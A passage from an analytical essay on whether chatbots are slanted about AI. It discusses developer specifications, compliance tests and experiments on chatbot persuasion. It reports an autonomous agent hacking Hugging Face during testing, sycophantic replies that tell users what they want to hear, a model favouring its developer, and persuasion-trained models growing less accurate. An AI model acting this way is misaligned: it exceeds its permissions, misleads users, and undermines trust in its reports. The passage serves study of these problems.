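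The optimism rule was in the same chapter as those two sections, so it has probably been removed too, although OpenAI doesn't mention this in its release notes. If so, Vara's objection applies to a superseded document. The rule's effects could outlast it, because models that learned from the old version remain in use until OpenAI retires them.

### Whether models follow their specifications

A developer's rules affect the public only if models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models do by generating prompts aimed at individual statements in a developer's specification, collecting the replies and having language models judge them. The minimum standard is that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, the researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

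*SpecEval* tested the rule "Be rationally optimistic", in its April 2025 version. In one test on the *SpecEval* poster, a student who keeps failing asks for a comment that guarantees success if they stay hopeful and doesn't mention practical steps. The reply promised that success was "bound to come". In a similar example, GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered balanced encouragement.

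The model's reply to the student may not have violated the specification, because OpenAI lets users override this rule by explicit request and the student explicitly asked for a guarantee. The reply may still have broken other rules, such as those on honesty. The model became too optimistic because the student wanted it to be, which looks more like sycophancy than built-in optimism.

OpenAI has also tested its own models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and replies with a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

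| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

The model that did the grading also received the highest score. This might be a coincidence, and Żatuchin's reanalysis found little sign that models favour their own writing, but a grader from another developer would have removed the doubt. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people ask them.

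Neither study shows whether models are objective about AI. Guo and Wolfe had fewer than three prompts for each point, far too few to measure whether models follow the optimism rule, and the examples of that rule in *SpecEval* are about a student's exams. A model could comply with 89% of a specification and still fail on questions about AI.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its counterpart to the Model Spec, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue, a difference the October update widened.

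Anthropic and OpenAI also tell their models different things about AI. Anthropic writes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, and describes its decision to build it as a bet that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. It asks Claude to put safety first during the current period, partly because Claude may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI's optimism rule contains nothing comparable.

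Under the constitution, Claude should weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. It should also assess Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as anything else. Claude doesn't seem to fully manage this, since Betley and colleagues found that its answers about the AI bubble favoured Anthropic.

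Candour about AI's dangers isn't neutral either, since a model trained on Anthropic's document learns that AI is perilous and that a careful company is right to build it, which many critics and enthusiasts of AI would dispute. A fair comparison would put the same broad questions about AI to Claude and ChatGPT and count how often each raises serious risks unprompted. It would also include the question of whether companies like Anthropic should exist, because a model could be frank about AI's dangers and still repeat its developer's answer.

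### Operators' instructions and the user's own views

The company that runs a chatbot can give the model standing instructions in a system message, which users normally don't see. OpenAI can also add messages that even the chatbot's developer may not see. These instructions can change a model's manner without retraining. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in an update it described as a system prompt change.

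In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The pledge doesn't bind other companies that build on its models. For example, an investment app could presumably tell the model to be enthusiastic about AI shares, much as America.gov's operator probably dictated its assistant's odd wording.

Researchers can test for such instructions by asking the same question in the app and through the developer's programming interface, where they control most of the instructions. If the slant appears only in the app, the app's operator is the likely cause. Kauk's models had no standing instructions from an operator and their answers were still about 10%, so operators' instructions can't be the main source of that figure.

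Sycophancy requires a different test, in which the question stays the same and the person asking changes. A researcher could put Kauk's question to a model three times: once with no introduction, once from someone who says they run an AI start-up, and once from someone who says they campaign for a pause in AI development. If the answers were 10%, 4% and 25%, much of what the model told the founder and the campaigner would reflect their own opinions. The answer without an introduction would be the best estimate of the model's default, though even then the question might suggest that the user is worried.

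OpenAI has been trying to reduce this tendency since at least February 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes guidance from that month, which called for the model to be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. The October 2026 version also covers what a model remembers about its users. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that people who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. Under the same principle, the founder and the campaigner would get the same account of AI risk.

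In practice, though, ChatGPT users don't all get the same model. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an announcement from the same day that GPT-6 would use less flattering language for people with free accounts, the cheaper Go plan or no account. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. The announcement concerned flattery, which isn't identical to agreement.

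### Who gains from optimism, and who from alarm

The argument about specifications stems from a suspicion that the companies that sell AI have a financial motive to make their models optimistic about it, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to buy it. Vara's title calls ChatGPT's optimism self-serving, and Bojić and colleagues suspected a conflict of interest for similar reasons.

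OpenAI's own statements give this some support. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as part of both the company's mission and "the economic engine that drives our business". *AI progress and recommendations* predicts that people's lives can be much better in a world of widely shared abundance, but concedes that the economic transition may be very difficult. The September sentence in the Model Spec also promised abundance. OpenAI evidently put its own outlook into the Model Spec, but this doesn't show that it did so to increase sales. People who start AI companies usually believe in technology, and might have written the same sentence even if it earned them nothing.

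Others suspect the opposite, that talk of extinction serves the industry. It suggests to investors that the industry's products are extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules for dangerous systems may burden large companies less than their small competitors. Talk of extinction may also distract from current harms, as El Louadi argues.

Each suspicion makes predictions about what models should say.

| What researchers found | If developers train for optimism | If developers train for alarm |
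|---|---|---|
| Models put existential risk at about 10% when asked | Unexpected | Expected |
| Superintelligence seldom appears in models' descriptions of 2050 | Expected | Unexpected |
| Models overestimate pay for AI jobs | Expected | No clear prediction |
| GPT models don't favour OpenAI on the AI bubble | Unexpected | No clear prediction |

Neither suspicion fits the evidence well. A combined theory, that developers gain whenever AI seems important, whether wonderful or terrible, would fit the first and third rows. But it is hard to test, because it counts both reassurance and alarm as marketing, so almost any answer confirms it.

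A third possibility is that commercial interest favours bland answers. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its specification. An answer that dismissed the danger could embarrass the company after an accident, and one that predicted doom could frighten customers. The safest reply would mention some risks and some benefits and commit to very little. ChatGPT's reply to Il Foglio roughly fits that description, but an honest writer might write the same thing when the evidence is unclear, so we can't infer the motive from the reply.

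Comparing developers would be more informative than comparing tones. If commercial interest shapes the answers, a model from a university or non-profit should describe AI differently from a company's model of similar ability. If the two describe it similarly, human writing and ordinary preference training are enough to explain the answers. The university or non-profit would have to avoid training its model on a commercial model's output, since the model could pick up the commercial slant that way.

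### What a fair default answer would need

Developers have worked hardest to measure fairness between political parties, which is different from fairness about AI. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* aims for no political bias in any direction and describes an automated test for it. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the details of that work don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Optimism about technology also exists on both the left and the right, so a model could treat the two sides perfectly evenly and still oversell AI to everyone.

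If someone asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous and gives no hint of their own view, a fair answer would separate what has happened from what people predict. Scams, costly errors and some failures of control have happened. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's earlier disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. It would be equally wrong to treat every kind of lost control as speculation or to treat extinction as established.

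When making predictions, a fair answer would report the range of expert opinion, not just a single figure such as "about 10%". Even a short answer could say that AI is useful in medicine and science, that it already causes harm through fraud and mistakes, and that researchers disagree widely about whether far more capable systems could escape human control. It could also mention how AI may affect people's ability to run their own lives, which both experts and the public told Pew they care about.

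It would also help if the chatbot said who made it. We would expect a human adviser who worked for an AI company to disclose this before telling us whether AI was safe. Disclosure wouldn't remove any slant in the answer, but it would let readers take it into account. A sensible rule would limit disclosure to questions about AI's effects, AI companies and the laws that govern them, since it would be pointless when someone asks how to fix a spreadsheet.

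The main objection is that balance can mislead. Listing five benefits beside five risks suggests that the two sides roughly cancel, though a small chance of extinction is hardly comparable to a faster way to write emails. Balance also depends on which opinions mark the ends of the range. Someone who hears from one expert certain of doom and another who sees no danger will place the reasonable view about halfway between them, but would place it elsewhere after hearing from two moderate experts. Where the evidence favours one side, equal treatment misinforms people, so a chatbot shouldn't give equal space to the claim that AI systems only ever do what people ask.

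In the February 2025 version of its guidance, OpenAI expected its models to take clear positions on matters such as disinformation, according to The Decoder. Applying this approach to AI requires someone to decide which questions about AI are settled, and the people best placed to do so often work for the companies that build it.

Vara drew on the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison to make a related point. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT’s Self-Serving Optimism* (2025) reproduces a passage from their book *Objectivity* that compares objectivity to a contraption soldered together from mismatched parts of bicycles, alarm clocks and steam pipes. For a chatbot, objectivity includes both neutrality between opinions and accuracy about the facts, and the two can conflict when the question is about AI. An answer that gives equal room to Yann LeCun's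 very low estimate of the risk and Dan Hendrycks's very high one is neutral between the two men, but it doesn't tell the reader how many researchers agree with either.

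## Whether chatbot answers change opinions at all

Most experiments on whether chatbot answers change opinions concern subjects other than AI, such as immigration, the death penalty and old labour disputes. They show that chatbots instructed to persuade can move opinions a fair amount, at least for a while. There is less evidence on the ordinary answers that most people read, and the results are more mixed.

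### GPT-4o's default summaries of history

In their history experiment, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to one of four versions of the summaries: Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's default, and two GPT-4o versions with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. After each summary, people answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

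| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the change, since both averages are about midway between those two stances.

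The default result is also fragile, because the researchers found no detectable effect when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect in any of them. And because everyone read something, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia moved people from their earlier opinions.

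The word "default" also needs qualifying, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. They checked that the liberal framing persisted when they used a simpler instruction, and that it appeared in summaries of many similar events.

### How to read the size of an effect

A difference of 0.1 points means little unless we know how much people's opinions vary anyway. The standardised effect, often written d, divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation:

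d = difference in averages / standard deviation.

For the default summaries, dividing the 0.10-point difference by the d of 0.14 gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 puts the average reader of GPT-4o's summaries to the left of about 56% of Wikipedia's readers, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. A question that split Wikipedia's readers evenly would then split GPT-4o's readers about 56 to 44, with the majority on the left.

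The same d can correspond to different numbers of points. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with people about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.836 standard deviations. The standard deviation was therefore about 1.44 points (1.20 / 0.836), twice as large as in the history experiment, so a d of 0.14 would have been 0.2 points.

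We can compare raw shifts across studies by converting them to a 100-point scale. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so a shift of 0.1 is 0.1 / 4, or 2.5 points out of 100. Researchers often call these "percentage points", which readers can confuse with changes in the share of people who support something. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other.

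### Natural conversations with no detectable effect

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models sway people's opinions in conversation without being told to, and found no effect. Their 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, participants first had three minutes to talk to a model that had leaned left or right on that topic in earlier tests. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

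The natural conversations changed support for the model's side by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the top of the confidence interval, the odds of supporting the model's side would rise by a factor of 1.17, which turns an even split into about 54 to 46. That upper limit is a little less than the history result would imply, even though Aldahoul and colleagues compared models that leaned in opposite directions, which should have widened the gap. Telling a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points.

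The difference in topics may explain the conflict with the history experiment. Americans have heard arguments about gun control for years, but few have a settled view of a strike in 1919. Aldahoul and colleagues also recorded only support or opposition, so they would have missed people whose opinions shifted without changing sides. They measured each model's political leaning from survey answers and similar forced choices, but a model that picks the liberal option on a questionnaire may produce little liberal content in a three-minute conversation.

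If a model scores high on a questionnaire about AGI, or overestimates the salaries of machine learning engineers, its answers to users won't necessarily favor AI in a way that influences anyone.

### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

People also encounter opinions from AI while writing. In a March 2026 study in Science Advances, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested writing assistants that suggest the next few words. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

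In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group had an AI assistant that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A second group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

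Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their opinions. This finding is weaker than the main one because participants were not randomly assigned to refuse the suggestions, so those who did may have differed from the control group to begin with.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, handled this kind of problem better because the researchers had asked for opinions weeks before the writing task. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and votes for people with felony convictions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional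 ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that there are several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

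The researchers prompted this bias by choosing each assistant's side. An ordinary writing assistant might add a hopeful phrase about AI to a school essay now and then, which is much less exposure than a steady supply of arguments for one position. But the result suggests that studies of reading alone could underestimate AI's influence, now that so many people write with it.

### Chatbots told to persuade

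Studies of deliberate persuasion give a rough idea of how much a conversation with a chatbot can change opinions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared how well a chatbot and a human could persuade people that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Of the 5,198 participants, some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who could not afford college, and some watched an unrelated video. On a 1-to-5 index, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.363 points and the teacher by 0.349, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

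Half of the people who talked with the chatbot read that it was human. This made no difference to how much their opinions changed (0.00 points), so people didn't discount the arguments for coming from a machine.

The researchers had chosen the teacher's video because it had worked well before, but it was longer than most political advertisements. Their second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, therefore used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer Claude model. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.059 points.

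In a different contest a year later, AI was clearly more persuasive than people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary online workers shifted agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and frontier models by about 12.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

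AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower model as more human-like, so seeming human can't be the main source of AI's persuasiveness.

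This probably explains much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. Their chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the average single reply from the models in the later study, and its instructions emphasised rapport and listening.

The table puts these results on a 100-point scale.

| What people encountered | Compared with | Original result | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
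| Default history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia's summaries | 0.10 on a 1–5 scale | 2.5 |
| Slanted writing assistant (Dolan) | Writing alone | Nearly 0.5 on a 1–5 scale | About 12 |
| Chatbot on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | Unrelated video | 0.363 on a 1–5 scale | 9.1 |
| AI on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Neutral chat | 12.9 on a 0–100 scale | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT on economic misconceptions (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | The same people beforehand | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 30 |

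The last figure isn't comparable with the others. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for holding a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a less extreme answer the second time even without a conversation. ChatGPT was also arguing for a view that most academic economists share.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up. An earlier study of 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

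If persuasion depends on the number of claims, leaving facts out could shift opinion. An answer with nine facts about AI's benefits and one about loss of control might mainly push readers toward a favorable view of AI, even if all ten were true. Nobody has tested this for opinions about AI, and the claims in these experiments all came from a partner arguing for one side.

Conversations can also change behaviour. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and on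 behaviour were uncorrelated. A chatbot's effect on what people think about AI regulation might therefore not predict its effect on whether they write to a politician about it.

### How long the effects last

Chen and colleagues questioned 3,412 of their participants again after five weeks. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 points and the teacher's from 0.349 to 0.196, so about 57% of each effect remained.

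The effects mostly fade over longer periods. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 rerated the policies. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

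The two sets of results suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect kept falling at the rate Chen and colleagues observed, less than 1% would remain after ten months, but about 14% of AI's effect on opinions of the British policies remained. The comparison is loose because the issues, models and participants all differed.

If the 2.5-point effect of the default history summaries fades in the same way, less than half a point out of 100 would remain after ten months. People who use a chatbot every day might renew the effect before it fades, or they might grow used to its slant and stop responding. None of these experiments tested months of repeated exposure.

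### Why some warnings worked

The research on warnings seems contradictory. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. Their colleague Mor Naaman said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot cut persuasion by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The warning told people that language models can sound confident without being balanced, may have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate. The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans and a chatbot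 that had been given such instructions. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

The difference between the tasks most likely explains the conflict. In a conversation, the arguments come from the chatbot, and a person on guard can dispute them. A writing assistant's suggestions appear in the person's own essay while they are still working out what to say. If opinions shift because people adjust them to fit what they have written, knowing that the assistant is biased may do little to prevent the shift.

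DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts support this. Before the conversation about economics, they told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. Participants who saw it also wrote more and argued more. A notice about bias in general, which mentioned no party and said that AI labs try to correct bias, reduced persuasion less.

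The content of the warnings may also matter. Orchinik and Rand told people that someone may have instructed the model to persuade them. Accounts differ on what Williams-Ceci and colleagues told their participants. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, while Science News compares the warning to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes gives people no reason to suspect that the errors all favor one side.

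Chance could also have played a part. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment had 1,216 participants, about as many as the autocomplete experiment that tested warnings. On its own, it produced only borderline results (p = 0.053 for the general warning and 0.046 for the specific one). An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a small benefit from a warning.

The 48.1% figure is also less solid than it looks, because it averages percentage reductions across topics and studies. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift among people who got no warning. Neither average is wrong, since they weight the studies differently, but "roughly half" makes the warning look more effective.

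Warnings do harm if they also make people distrust good answers. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that participants became less willing to use AI to challenge their own opinions. In their experiment, the warning made an accurate correction less persuasive.

General knowledge of AI protects people from a chatbot's influence less than a timely warning does. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which people talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises that research as finding that knowing more about AI reduced the models' influence only weakly, and that recognising the bias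 did little.

Nobody has tested a suitable warning for chatbots' default answers about AI. Orchinik and Rand's warning text would be misleading if it implied that someone had told ChatGPT to make people optimistic. A truthful version might say that the company behind the chatbot profits from AI and that the chatbot's answers may leave things out.

### Conversational style

A conversational style may make a chatbot's false statements easier to believe. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people they were testing a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed that ginger can treat cancer better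 than chemotherapy.

Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others had a button for checking it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of those with the button clicked it, and trust fell only among them. Some may have clicked because they already had doubts, so the button may not have caused all of the difference.

This result is compatible with that of Hou and colleagues, who found almost no effect from human-like verbs in articles about AI, because Liao and Sundar varied how the chatbot spoke to the user and measured whether people believed its health claims. Their experiment suggests that a friendly chatbot might also be more convincing about AI, whether its answer was reassuring or alarming. But McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect, and in the debating study the amount of information mattered more than seeming human.

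### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

All of these experiments put people in situations they had not chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, analysing about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They used a Claude model to search the conversations for signs that a user might end up with distorted beliefs or let Claude make moral judgments or important personal decisions for them.

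Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. The second figure is probably an underestimate, since people rarely return to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

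The most common cause was sycophancy, in which Claude emphatically endorsed what the user already believed. Outright invention was less common. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those on software.

These findings are reassuring about delusions but provide very little evidence about slant. A conversation counted as severe only if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or fabricated information. An accurate but hopeful answer about AI would almost never qualify, and neither would GPT-4o's history summaries, although they moved opinions slightly. The researchers also had only the conversations, with no record of what people believed before and after them. Default answers could shift millions of opinions slightly without changing the 0.076%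 figure.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems more positively than average. Training models on users' approval could therefore reward the answers most likely to mislead.

### What carries over to opinions about AI

A chatbot instructed to persuade could probably move opinions about AI, since such chatbots have moved opinions on every kind of policy that researchers have tried. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, and it is uncertain whether default answers have any effect at all.

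Prior knowledge is one reason. A person who has never heard of the Seattle strike can't compare a summary of it with what they already know. In the debating study, AI's persuasive effect exceeded that of human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Most people have heard a great deal about AI and jobs, but probably much less about how a system might escape human control, so a chatbot may have more influence on their views about loss of control. However, interest in politics and news consumption made no detectable difference to persuasion in an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, which is some evidence against putting too much weight on knowledge.

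Firm opinions should also reduce the effect. Wise and colleagues had 336 people discuss American defence spending with a chatbot that framed the same facts neutrally, in favour of cuts or in favour of increases. The framing moved people's preferences on average, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some people's positions became more extreme. This was a small exploratory study of a single issue, and 178 of the 514 recruits did not complete it.

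Opinions about AI may be less firm than opinions about defence. Some of the many Americans who tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited about AI may have no settled view. Others may have thought carefully and concluded that AI is both promising and dangerous, and they would be hard for a chatbot to persuade. If AI becomes a partisan issue, persuasion could become even harder, as it did when DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

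The biggest difference is that a chatbot talking about AI is talking about itself. Readers might discount its reassurances as self-interested. They might also treat it as an expert, or give extra weight to its warnings because they seem to go against its interests. Chen and colleagues found that people were just as persuadable when they knew they were talking to an AI, but Claude was discussing college fees, in which it had no obvious stake, so the finding may not apply when a chatbot discusses AI.

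Talking to a chatbot can also change what people think of AI, whatever the subject. Someone who gets a clear, useful answer about gardening may decide that AI is more capable or more pleasant than they had thought, even though the answer didn't mention AI. This hardly matters in an experiment on immigration, but in one on AI, researchers could mistake it for the effect of what the chatbot said. To separate the two effects, they would need to give some people the same text about AI under a human author's name, and have others talk to the chatbot about something unrelated.

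## Experiments on opinions about AI itself

Headlines and talks have shifted people's answers to questions about AI by several points out of 100 in a single sitting. There is much less evidence about the effect of chatbots. The closest experiment dealt with how chatbots should behave. No published randomised study appears to have measured how a chatbot's default or slanted answers affect people's views on existential risk, government regulation of AI or trust in AI.

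### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments tested the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so participants read a model's text, although the content came from journalists.

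Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-values correct for testing 69 hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Out of 100 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | +7.0 | under 0.01 |
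| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | +6.3 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | +3.4 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | +4.5 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | +3.0 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | +1.6 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | +4.0 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | +0.8 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | −4.7 | 0.051 |
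| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | +1.2 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 6 or 7 points on the shorter scale. On the longer scale, the increase was about half as large and less reliable. The only sign of distraction was the 4.7-point fall in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

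This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make individuals less worried about bias or job losses. But Freire and colleagues note that it leaves open whether existential risk draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, since governments have limited time and money, while a survey respondent can rate every risk highly. For chatbots, the result implies only that developers can't easily defend leaving extinction out of default answers by claiming that it would make readers less worried about other risks.

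### A book talk at Harvard

A live argument can change people's views more than headlines can, at least if they are new to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of attendees before and after the event, which asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

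| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Across all 89 people who completed both surveys, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only one of them had heard nothing about the arguments before. The audience was unusual in that half of it put the risk at around 50% or higher before Soares spoke, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers whose survey question Kestin and Soares adapted.

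The pattern by experience is suggestive, but it rests on very few people. The 60% is nine people and the 20% is two. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, but there would be about an 8% chance of that even if experts were as likely to do so as people who had heard a great deal. Their expertise was also self-reported. The survey asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so people who found the arguments surprising might have decided they hadn't known much before.

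There was also no control group. Attendees answered the same question again right after hearing a case for alarm, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected, even though the survey was anonymous. About half of the 180 attendees did not complete both surveys. The result is consistent with the debating study, in which AI persuaded people more if they knew little about the issue, but it can't show how much a similar talk would change the views of people who would never attend one.

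### Extinction as a campaign message

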